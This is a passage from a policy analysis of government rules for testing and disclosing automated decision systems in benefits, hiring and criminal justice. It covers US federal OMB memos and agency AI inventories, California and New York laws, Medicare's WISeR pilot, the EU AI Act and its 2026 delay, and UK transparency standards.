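That may be true, but an applicant cannot know whether an employer had switched on a feature. Workday also pointed out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most applications end in rejection or silence. A better test would compare the impact ratios of similar employers with and without the feature.

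For the age claim, even that comparison is not yet possible. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age because the data obtained in the case doesn't include it. New York's audits leave out age as well. Lin is due to hear both of Workday's requests on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the group, people who want to continue would have to pursue their age claims separately, and each would first have to find out whether the software had scored them.

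## Testing and disclosure duties on American agencies, from 2020

New York City and Colorado wrote their hiring laws mainly for companies. Since 2020 the federal government has required its own agencies first to list the artificial intelligence they use and later to test the riskiest systems. Some states have placed similar duties on their agencies. Agencies usually decide for themselves which systems are risky enough for these duties to apply, so the amount of testing depends heavily on how officials interpret the definition of a risky system.

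### From a list to a duty to test

In December 2020, President Trump ordered federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. Congress later wrote the requirement into law. The early lists were unreliable. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Department of Homeland Security did not verify its entries, and one of the two cybersecurity uses it listed was not AI. Listing a system that isn't AI does little harm, but an agency that doesn't check its entries is also unlikely to notice what is missing.

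In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, issued memo M-24-10, which added a duty to test AI that affected people's rights or safety. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, AI was "rights-impacting" if its output served "as a principal basis" for a decision about a specific person or organization and had a significant effect. Agencies had to assess, test and monitor such systems or stop using them. They also had to look for disparities between groups and notify people of adverse decisions that resulted from AI.

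The second Trump administration replaced that memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memo merged the two labels into one, "high-impact". It kept most of the testing requirements but dropped the general duty to notify people. It requires agencies to watch for effects that may violate civil rights laws, rather than to test separately for disparities. That is a weaker duty now that the government has narrowed its view of what those laws forbid.

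M-25-21 governs only federal agencies, so it doesn't apply to a state that runs Medicaid or unemployment insurance with federal money. It also creates no rights for the public, so someone who lost benefits because of an untested federal system would have to sue under another law.

### What the 2025 memo requires

AI is high-impact under M-25-21 when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety, or access to jobs and government services. A system can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

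OMB also listed 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include the three fields in which the early lawsuits arose:

- **Benefits:** applications for critical services, continued eligibility, fraud detection, penalties, and the allocation of care under public insurance.
- **Federal employment:** screening, hiring, pay, promotion, discipline and dismissal.
- **Criminal justice:** risk assessments of individuals, and decisions about reoffending, sentencing, parole, probation and bail.

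If officials think that a use on the list is not really high-impact, they must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. For uses that are high-impact, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Run tests that reflect expected real-world results, and plan for the risks |
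| Impact assessment | Complete one before use and update it periodically |
| Monitoring | Keep checking for faults and for harm to privacy or civil rights |
| Training | Teach staff to interpret the output, and assess whether they can |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
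| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

The impact assessment must state the system's purpose and compare its expected benefit with the existing process. It must also cover the quality of the data, the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and the schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The signature makes it harder for officials to claim later that nobody was responsible.

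An agency that cannot see a vendor's code still has to test the system. It can submit cases and study the output, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. For example, a benefits agency could submit 500 old claims that experienced staff had already decided correctly and count how often the system's decisions differed. Houston's school district could have done little testing of this kind on its teacher scores, because nobody had correct scores to compare them with.

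The memo sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't specify which errors to count. Unlike Canada's directive, it doesn't require agencies to publish their impact assessments. Its definition of AI excludes any system that runs only on rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging formula was such a rule, so the memo would not have required an American agency to test a copy of it. A simple model can still count as AI if its makers derived it from data, so this exclusion should not exempt PATTERN, the federal prison score.

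A chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system after finding that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably hinder critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB, and the agency must normally publish a summary. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the officer certifies them. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document the minimum practices for every other high-impact system or safely stop using it.

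### How the "principal basis" test narrows coverage

Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, almost 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They labeled 12% as high-impact, compared with about 16% under the 2024 labels. The number of such uses still rose, from roughly 340 to 430. The share fell partly because NASA began listing hundreds of research projects.

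For another 110 uses, agencies accepted that OMB's presumption applied but concluded that the use was not high-impact. Many reasoned that the AI was not a principal basis for any decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that this is hard to judge when software informs a person, and that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

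Suppose an agency's software scores 10,000 benefit claims for fraud, and investigators examine the 500 with the highest scores. The investigators decide each case on the evidence they find, so the agency could argue that the score is not a principal basis for any finding of fraud. But the score alone determined which claims were investigated. Friedler's test would clearly cover this system. It would also cover many harmless search tools, but agencies could apply lighter checks to those, since M-25-21 already calls for practices in proportion to the risk.

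The Department of Health and Human Services labeled only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* The Department of Homeland Security gave 23% of its uses that label, and the Department of Veterans Affairs gave it to 59%. Four of the health department's uses had carried the Biden-era labels the year before, but none of them was now listed as high-impact. One of the four organizes information about the parents of children separated from their families. The department reasoned that the tool only extracts details from notices. That is a fair argument if staff also read the notices, but the department reported that the tool was designed to save them from tracking the information manually.

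Another of the department's planned tools would read essays from applicants for nursing and health service scholarships and do "the first cut at scoring," according to its entry. The department did not list this tool as presumed high-impact. It is unclear from the entry whether a person would read the essays that scored badly, which matters more to an applicant than who signs the final decision.

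### The deadline of April 3, 2026

Reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. Their findings, in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, show everything from apparent compliance to silence:

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
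| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use, which removes personal information from records |
| NASA | Reported proper safeguards for its one high-impact use, but listed its monitoring and independent review as unfinished |
| State | Met some requirements for two uses; gave no information about appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the high-impact label from one use; had not met all requirements for another |
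| Energy | Removed the label from both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce | Published no update |

An agency may have a legitimate reason to change a label. The Energy Department's two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, and probably should not have been labeled high-impact. But changing a label is easier than getting a waiver, which may explain why waivers were so rare. The Energy Department reported a waiver for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it had already classified the tool as not high-impact.

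The Justice Department's silence was more serious, because it had labeled 36% of its uses high-impact. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* had earlier reported that several of the department's agencies had not completed the required assessments, though they said the work was in progress. Without that paperwork, an outsider could not tell whether the department had tested its tools or should have switched them off.

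The Veterans Affairs entries also call for some caution because all of these inventories are self-reported. Some offices are unsure what to include or how much detail to give, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* points out. A completed field shows only that an official claims to have run a test, and the system may not have passed it.

### Homeland Security revises its list

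DHS published its updated AI inventory in July 2026, more than three months late. The department had over 50 high-impact uses at various stages and had filled in most of the missing information about safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). People outside the department could not tell which of those safeguards had existed in April.

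Some inventory entries became less informative. Customs and Border Protection decided that a mobile identity tool for travelers was not high-impact, gave no reason, and deleted its earlier answers about risk. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved its license plate reader back to the pilot stage, where the minimum practices do not fully apply, although the tool had been operating since September 2025. ICE also disclosed that it had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, though its previous inventory had described the tool as not yet deployed.

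ICE retired two tools that closely resemble the ones in the earlier court cases. One, the "Hurricane Score," rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. ICE had used it since February 2019, before it had any federal duty to list it. The other was a résumé screener that ICE had introduced only in January 2026. The department did not publish its reasons, so it's unclear whether the tools failed a test, fell out of use, or would have cost too much to bring into compliance.

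In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's own minimal standards. Since then, a directive that took effect in September has allowed the department's chief AI officer to waive any of its AI rules, including the ban on improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that a rule with a built-in waiver is not a rule (quoted in Wilkinson, 2026: *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*).

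The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so the conditions in M-25-21 should still apply when the officer waives a minimum practice for a high-impact system. The new power matters more for rules that exist only in the department's directive, because critics found no requirement that the officer notify the public or set an end date when waiving them.

### Hiring software and independent review

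The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which removed the Uniform Guidelines from federal hiring rules earlier in 2026, wants agencies to use more AI in hiring. Its chief information officer thought some agencies had been "overly cautious" in treating every hiring tool as high-impact, as Alder (2026) reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*. In August, OPM issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), its own interpretation of the OMB memo.

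OPM says that résumé screening, candidate summaries and even scores that rank applicants are typically not high-impact if an official independently reviews the applicant's file and uses it to justify the decision. The official must be able to trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers. If officials merely approve the software's results or repeat its reasons, the agency must treat the tool as high-impact.

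This reading is more careful than the one some agencies had adopted, because it depends on what reviewers actually do. It also limits how much time a tool can save without becoming high-impact. Suppose 500 people apply for a job, and an official needs ten minutes to read each file or one minute to read an AI summary of it. Reading every file takes about 83 hours, while reading only the summaries takes about eight. Software that points to the right page of a file could save some of the difference, but an agency can save all 75 hours only by skipping the review that keeps the tool out of the high-impact category.

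Agencies may not have enough staff for the review. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that in October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts. Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Alder that summaries and recommendations will obviously influence hiring decisions, even if the minimum practices don't cover the tools that produce them.

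Tools that are not high-impact must still be job-related, and OPM expects agencies to check their accuracy by sampling results, particularly where an applicant would be rejected. Such a sample could show whether officials ever disagree with the software. If they approved 499 of 500 recommendations, either the tool is very accurate or the officials are not really reviewing its output. A second group of reviewers who had not seen the recommendations could help show which.

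### California finds its high-risk systems

California's AB 302, signed in October 2023, requires a yearly inventory of the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose. A system is high-risk if it assists or replaces human discretion in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The law covers systems that only advise, so it is broader on this point than the federal test.

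The first report listed no high-risk systems at all. The second, California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*, appeared in June 2026 and listed six in use:

| System | What it does | Testing described |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Helps choose rehabilitation programs for prisoners | Periodic validation by outside researchers |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Predicts felony arrests within three years of release | Revalidation by a university |
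| Parole violation system | Recommends penalties for violations and when to end parole | Checks that the software gives the intended result; reports on how often staff depart from it |
| Unemployment fraud tool from Thomson Reuters | Helps decide which claimants must supply more information | Internal reviews and monitoring with the vendor |
| Proctorio | Flags possible cheating in university exams | None |
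| Turnitin | Flags student essays that AI may have written | None by the university, though it cites outside studies that found false positives |

At least one of these systems, COMPAS, was far from new, since researchers had studied it in California's prisons as early as 2007. Such omissions are easy because each agency's own technology chief decides whether its systems meet the definition. The California Department of Technology then interviews the agencies that reported a high-risk system to confirm that it belongs on the list. The department can use these interviews to remove a system listed by mistake, but not to find one that an agency left out.

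In the second survey, six agencies withdrew seven systems in this way. Most of the withdrawals look correct, since they included traffic research, cybersecurity software and a camera system. The department does not explain why COMPAS and the others were missing from the first survey. The most likely reason is that officials thought of the scores as advice to staff and overlooked the word "assist" in the law.

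The law's examples of significant decisions may also have been misleading. They cover housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice, but not welfare or unemployment benefits, so the unemployment agency had to name its own category. The departments that run California's social services and its Medicaid program reported no high-risk systems, which may be correct if their software only applies fixed eligibility rules. One agency withdrew a funding portal from the list partly because it used no machine learning, statistics or data analytics to determine eligibility. As with the federal memo, a system that applies a faulty rule could therefore stay off the list.

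The inventory gives no error rates for any of the six systems in use, but some entries contain details that could help a prisoner's lawyer. Staff may override a COMPAS result they think is wrong, but the prison department cannot change an automated static risk score. People with the highest static risk score cannot join the state's community reentry programs. A prisoner who wants to challenge the score must appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record. As with Eric Loomis's COMPAS score, a challenge could correct an error in the record but not a faulty weight in the scoring formula.

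### New York State's duties

New York State began with much stronger duties. Its LOADinG Act, signed in December 2024, required human oversight when agencies used automated systems in decisions about benefits or rights. Agencies had to assess each system's impact at least every two years, including tests for accuracy and bias, and stop using any system that produced discriminatory results. They had to publish the assessments but could withhold parts for reasons such as privacy or computer security.

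An amendment in early 2025 focused on disclosing automated employment tools and keeping a central inventory of AI systems, neither of which requires testing. Another law on agencies' automated decisions followed in December 2025.

### Medicare's AI reviews and the public record

An inventory entry is usually only a few lines long, so anyone who wants more detail has to request the underlying documents. A dispute over Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, shows how much such a request can obtain.

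Since January 1, 2026, Medicare patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures under a pilot called WISeR. Six private companies review the requests using AI. According to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026), they are paid based on requests that do not end in a paid claim, so they can earn more when patients go without the procedure. A clinician must review every denial. A company also loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, but this safeguard works only when patients appeal.

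Decisions about care under public insurance are on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, but WISeR was not one of the two high-impact uses the health department reported. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *WISeR Under Scrutiny* that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the pilot, maintains that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay. That could be enough to exempt the AI from the minimum practices under the "principal basis" test. Whether the AI should be exempt depends on how closely the clinicians examine each case.

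On January 29, 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) asked CMS for records about the program, according to EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2026). EFF requested the companies' contracts, any audits, and any tests of the technology for accuracy, bias or invented information. Healthcare Dive reported that CMS acknowledged the request in February but released nothing, although the law usually gives agencies 20 business days to respond. EFF sued in March.

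The lawsuit produced about 1,000 pages by September, including the contracts, internal status reports and complaints from health care providers. EFF concluded that WISeR had caused widespread delays and denials of care and that there were reports of patient harm. Complaints come from people who had problems, so they can't show how often the companies wrongly denied a request. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) describes a second batch, which came out on October 27.

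That batch is harder to dismiss because it includes the agency's own warnings. Hanson reports that between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and denial patterns it questioned. CMS was therefore monitoring the companies and found problems within weeks. Patients and doctors in the six states didn't learn about the letters for at least seven months, and then only because of someone else's lawsuit.

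The public now knows how the government pays the companies and what it complained about, but much less about whether the AI works. EFF still says it is unclear whether the program has safeguards against bias and wrongful denials. A records request can only produce documents that exist, so if CMS never asked for an accuracy test, a court cannot order it to release one under the records law. An agency may also withhold a vendor's trade secrets. CMS could measure wrongful denials by having independent doctors review a random sample of refused requests, including those of patients who never appealed.

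## The European Union's AI Act and public bodies, from 2021

The European Union's AI Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, which leaves officials less discretion than in the United States, where agencies mostly decide for themselves which of their systems are risky. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. It binds both the companies that make AI systems and the public bodies that use them, in all 27 member states. Its main duties for benefits, employment and criminal risk tools were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them to December 2, 2027.

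### Three high-risk uses and one ban

The Act's list of high-risk uses, *Annex III*, includes all three fields:

| Field | Uses that count as high-risk | Earlier system with a similar use |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefits | Judging who qualifies for essential benefits or services, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them | Rotterdam's welfare fraud model |
| Employment | Recruiting and selecting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and evaluating performance | Houston's teacher scores |
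| Criminal risk | Assessing the risk that a person will offend or reoffend, unless the assessment rests solely on profiling | The Dutch probation tool OxRec |

The employment rules apply to public and private employers alike.

Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's behavior, finances, health or other personal aspects. The word "solely" makes the ban much narrower than a ban on all reoffending scores, but the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, omits it and lists the practice as "Individual criminal offence risk assessment or prediction". The ban would cover a tool that predicts crime from a person's age, debts and neighborhood, but probably not one that also counts convictions. The Act also allows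 tools that help a person assess someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime. A court may have to decide whether a vendor can avoid the ban by adding one old arrest to a score that is otherwise based on where people live.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, explains how the Commission reads the benefits category. Under the draft, a system that allocates scarce hours of home care is high-risk. So is a tool that flags benefit applications for possible fraud, even if a case handler investigates every flag, because the flag determines who faces delay, suspension or refusal. Adding a human to the process therefore does not affect whether a use is on the high-risk list. Many American agencies reached the opposite conclusion about software that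 only informs an official.

Some of the draft's boundaries are odd. For example, it excludes tax remission because that isn't a benefit or service as such. The full duties would therefore apply if a government gave a poor family money through a benefit, but not if it gave the same amount through a tax break.

### What the company must do

Suppose a company sells a city a model that reads disability benefit renewals and recommends whose payments to stop, like the one in the Canadian example. Under the Act, the company is the provider and the city is the deployer. A city that develops a model for its own use, as Amsterdam did, has the duties of both provider and deployer, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

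The company starts with risk management. It must identify how the model could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, reduce those risks, and test the model against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. This process continues throughout the system's life, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in its summary *High-risk AI systems*, so a single report before launch doesn't satisfy the duty.

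The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The company must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination. Rotterdam's model, trained on data about very few young people, would have had difficulty meeting the requirement for representative data.

The company then writes technical documentation on the model's design, data, tests and limits, and builds in automatic logging. Both the company and the city must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short for benefits disputes. Under Robodebt, people were asked by letter about earnings from up to five years before, and someone in a similar position would need records of what the software had done.

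The company must also state the model's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum and leaves the choice of measure open. Suppose the city processes 10,000 renewals, and 500 of these people no longer qualify. The model recommends stopping 700 payments, 300 correctly and 400 wrongly. It is right in 9,400 of the 10,000 cases, so the company can truthfully declare 94% accuracy, although a program that never stopped a payment would be 95% accurate and most of the people the model would cut off still qualify.

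Before selling the system, the company must check that it meets these requirements, a step called a conformity assessment. The company does this itself for benefits, employment and criminal risk tools. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor. The company then signs a declaration of conformity and gives the system the CE mark, which is also used on toys and electrical goods. A caseworker might reasonably take the mark to mean that somebody independent had tested the system, but the Act doesn't require this for these tools.

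### What the agency must do

The city must follow the company's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training, competence and authority to do it. The company must design the model so that these people can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override it. But the Act doesn't require the city to measure whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

Before first use, the city must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. This duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, according to the text of the Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*. For the disability model, the assessment has six parts:

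- the process in which staff will use the model
- how long and how often they will use it
- the groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific harms those people could suffer
- how human oversight will work
- what the city will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The city can write all of this without running the model on a single form, as with Canada's assessment. But the EU assessment has no score or levels, so a worrying answer doesn't trigger extra duties. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, argue that AI can affect rights beyond the 23 that the Act identifies.

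The journal article *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the assessment is a minimum standard, so national authorities may require more rigorous scrutiny before a public body uses a system. Vendors' duties, by contrast, are the same across the EU, because the Act is partly meant to let AI products move freely between countries. On this reading, the Netherlands could require its cities to publish their full assessments, but it couldn't set its own accuracy threshold for every vendor.

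The city must also register its use of the model and tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. If it stops a woman's payments based partly on the model's output, she has a right to a clear explanation of the model's role and the main elements of the decision. EU data protection law gives a comparable right only for decisions that count as solely automated. The Act's right also applies when a caseworker makes the decision, so she wouldn't have to prove that the caseworker relied heavily on the model's output.

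### What the public can see, and who checks

The EU's register is mostly public, but criminal risk tools used by law enforcement go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The Act's definition of law enforcement includes public authorities that carry out criminal penalties, so it probably covers probation services.

| Information | Benefits or hiring system | Criminal risk tool |
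|---|---|---|
| What the system is for | Public | Closed section |
| Its data and logic, in brief | Public | Not in the register |
| Instructions for use, with the declared accuracy | Public | Not in the register |
| Summary of a public body's rights assessment | Public | Not in the register |
| Technical documentation and logs | Available to authorities on request | Available to authorities on request |

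The public half of the register should be more informative than the American inventories. An advocate for the woman who lost her benefit could read the instructions, find the 94% figure and ask what it measured. Secrecy has some justification for police investigations but much less for a reoffending score, since a prisoner can't change his age at first arrest to lower his score.

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, oversee most of these duties. They can demand documents, order corrections and fine companies, and people can complain to them. For law enforcement systems, the supervisor must be a data protection authority or another body that meets the same independence conditions. A city must send the results of its rights assessment to the market surveillance authority, but it can start using the model without anyone approving them. Each country decides how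 far to allow fines against its own public bodies, so in some countries a city might face no fine.

Equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents. The 2026 amendment requires them to use this power through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain any missing records from the company or agency. This could help a small equality office that doesn't know which company to ask, but it also makes the office depend on how quickly the authority acts. These bodies keep any separate powers they have to demand information directly.

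### Exemptions for minor tasks

A company can exempt a system on the Act's high-risk list if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted, which should keep nearly every fraud score, job applicant ranking and reoffending score in the high-risk category, whatever an official does with the result.

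The exemption matters more for tools that handle documents. In the draft guidelines' example, a chatbot that answers a case handler's questions is exempt if it only retrieves facts, such as an applicant's age, but high-risk if it gives legal answers tailored to the applicant's case. The same software could easily do both. Its classification depends on the purpose the company states in its instructions and marketing, so the company has a reason to understate what the product can do and let users discover the rest.

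The draft also exempts software that summarizes medical reports, provided the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. If a summary leaves out the one symptom that makes someone eligible, a handler who reads only the summary will refuse the claim, and the tool will have influenced the decision as much as a score would.

Companies judge for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasons and register the system. An authority can reclassify the system and penalize a company that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The guidelines also treat connected modules as one system, to stop companies from splitting a high-risk product into parts that look harmless. The Commission has not yet adopted the final guidelines.

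### Formulas that aren't AI

The first question in the European Commission's help-site checklist, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, is whether a system is AI. The Act defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce an output. An explanatory passage in the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

Like the 2025 American memo, the Act would therefore not have covered Robodebt's averaging formula. In the Dutch childcare scandal, it would have covered the model that selected parents for checks, but not the rule that ruined them financially.

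Other formulas are harder to classify. Idaho's care budget formula and OxRec both used weights derived from old records, but once the weights are fixed, the software only does arithmetic. A regulator could classify the whole product as AI because its weights were learned from data, or as ordinary software because it doesn't learn in use. Hand-built systems aren't always excluded either, since the 2026 amendment's list of AI technologies includes "expert and knowledge-based systems".

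Data protection law still applies to software that falls outside the AI Act, and the Hague court struck down the SyRI legislation without deciding whether SyRI was AI. But the Act doesn't require an agency with a purely rule-based formula to complete a rights assessment, enter the formula in the EU register or test its accuracy.

### Systems that agencies already use

High-risk systems that are on the market or in use before December 2, 2027, are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

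The 2030 date was in the original Act, so the postponement makes no difference to a system that was already running by August 2026, such as the French family benefits score introduced in January 2026. But a newer system, such as a fraud model that a city launched in March 2027, would have had to comply from its first day under the old timetable. The city and its vendor now have until August 2030, unless the vendor significantly changes the design after December 2027. That is a delay of 41 months, compared with the 16 months by which the EU moved the general deadline.

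If a vendor supplies one city before the deadline, the exemption also covers later sales of the same type and model to others, as long as the design stays the same. For public authorities, this coverage also lasts until August 2030. A vendor with an untested product therefore has a reason to find its first customer by November 2027 and then leave the design unchanged, even if an update would make the product more accurate.

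### The argument over the delay

The Commission proposed the amendment on November 19, 2025, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. The European Union said it changed the date mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

The Act sets vague requirements, such as "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data, which European standards bodies are supposed to turn into procedures that engineers can follow. A company that meets an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October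 2026. By that update, they had published one standard, on how providers should manage quality, and the others were still in development.

The German AI industry association KIBV welcomed the Commission's original plan to end registration for systems that companies exempt from the high-risk rules, and supported tying the start of the duties to conditions instead of a fixed date (KIBV, 2026). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the EU's data protection authorities advised against ending registration, arguing that it would undermine accountability and public trust. The final law keeps the registration duty and sets fixed dates.

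Exempted systems will have shorter register entries. Companies no longer have to list the countries where they offer the system or summarize why it isn't high-risk. They must still name the condition they rely on, so a reader may learn that a company considers its tool "preparatory" but not how it reached that conclusion. Authorities can still ask for the full reasoning. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights and human rights groups, argues that the cuts will make it harder for outsiders to track these systems across countries. The cuts save companies little, since they must write down their reasons anyway.

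The amendment also lets an agency complete parts of the rights assessment by referring to its data protection impact assessment, or copying from it, where that document already covers the point. This avoids duplicate work, but EDRi fears that agencies will claim the data protection assessment covers everything. Such assessments tend to concentrate on data security, and a benefits model can harm people even when their data is secure.

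The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias when other data was not enough. The amendment extends this permission to the agencies that use those systems, and to makers and users of other AI, which could lead to better testing. A city could now check a purchased model for bias itself, under strict rules on security, sharing and storage. The amendment doesn't require anyone to run these additional checks. EDRi worries that sensitive data will become a routine part of AI development.

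In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticizes the amendment for delaying the Act's requirements for high-risk systems without fixing them, since Raposo thinks they demand too much. EDRi, by contrast, thinks the EU should have kept the date, given companies and agencies guidance, and funded regulators better.

The case for delay is strongest for the company's technical duties, because a vendor that guesses what "appropriate" accuracy means may have to redo its tests once the standard appears. The case is weaker for the agency's duties, because a city can write down whom its model affects, train its reviewers and set up a complaints process without an engineering standard. The EU could have started the agency's duties on time, at least where a regulator was ready to receive the results.

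The amendment postponed the rules on classification, requirements and obligations, but not the articles on registration and the right to explanation, which have applied since August 2026. But both articles depend on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify benefits, employment and criminal risk tools don't apply until December 2027. If a claimant asked for an explanation under the Act today, her agency would probably tell her that it has no high-risk systems yet.

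### The United Kingdom: a standard form and looser limits

The United Kingdom left the EU before the Commission proposed the Act and has no equivalent law. It relies on the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form the government introduced in November 2021. Public bodies use it to describe what a tool does, who is responsible for it, what data it uses, how it affects decisions and what risks they have considered. The form covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or deal with the public directly. It isn't limited to AI, so a harmful formula could qualify.

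The standard was voluntary at first. In February 2024 the government announced that it would make the standard mandatory for central departments, but through policy rather than statute. Departments were slow to comply. By January 2025 they and other public bodies had published only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then relaxed the limits on automated decisions that the country had inherited from the EU. Under the old rule, an organization could make a significant decision about someone by computer alone only with the person's explicit consent, under a contract or with specific legal authority. The new law generally allows such decisions if the organization informs the people affected and lets them comment, contest the result and get a human to intervene. The stricter limits remain for decisions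 based on sensitive data. They would still apply to the disability model because it uses health information, but might not apply to a model that stopped housing payments based on income records.

The change matters less for government than for companies, because public bodies could often already rely on a law that authorized their decisions. The new safeguards in both cases mostly help people after a decision and don't require anyone to publish an accuracy test.

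The best-known British evidence on a welfare model came from a freedom of information request, not from a documentation law or a register. In 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the welfare department's internal fairness analysis of software that screens applications for advances of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Officials said a human always made the final decision.
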